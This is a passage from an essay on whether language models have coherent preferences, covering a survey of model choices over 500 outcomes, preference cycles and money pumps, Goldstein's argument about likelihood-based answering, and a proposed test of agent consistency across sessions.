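This is evidence against the strong conclusion. Nobody seems to have set out to give these models orderly preferences about parrots, yet the more capable models had more orderly ones. Errors that vary more on long tasks don't contradict this, because a model can have orderly preferences and still carry out a long task erratically.

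The method may make the preferences look tidier than they are. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent rather than inconsistent. The models also had to answer "A" or "B", so they could not say that they had no way to compare the options. Thornley thinks an advanced agent might have gaps of this kind in its preferences.

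Even if fewer than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes form cycles, there can be many cycles. A list of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million such sets, so a rate of 1 percent would mean about 200,000 cycles, any one of which would be enough for someone to run a money pump.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a language model's choices must contain cycles because it selects words by how likely they are to come next, rather than choosing the option with the highest expected value. Suppose a model gives a 40 percent probability to the casing cracking, 40 percent to the motor failing, and no chance to both, which makes the probability of one or the other 80 percent. If it always gives the more likely answer, it will answer that the casing won't crack, that the motor won't fail, and that one of the two will happen.

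Preferences can go wrong in a similar way, because Condorcet's paradox can occur within a single model. Suppose a model thinks each of the three pump managers' rankings is equally likely to be the best. If it is asked about each pair of goals separately, it will choose speed over quality, quality over cost, and cost over speed, each with a probability of two thirds.

Goldstein's argument assumes that the model is unsure what to prefer, so it does not apply to a model that is certain of one ranking. It also applies mainly to questions asked in separate conversations, because within a single conversation the model can see its earlier choices and stick to them. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the underlying model from an agent that exists only for one conversation. Such an agent could be consistent across a project even if the model has no unified preferences, provided that its notes carry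 earlier decisions into each new session.

Neither the survey of 500 outcomes nor Goldstein's argument involves choices an agent makes while working. Among supermarket customers, consistency in an experiment did not predict consistency in shopping, and stated preferences about world events may be just as poor at predicting how a model designs pumps. A better test would give agents the same design decision in several projects, worded differently, with and without their notes from earlier sessions. Consistency that appeared only with the notes would come from the structure, while consistency that appeared without them and increased in larger models would come from the model.
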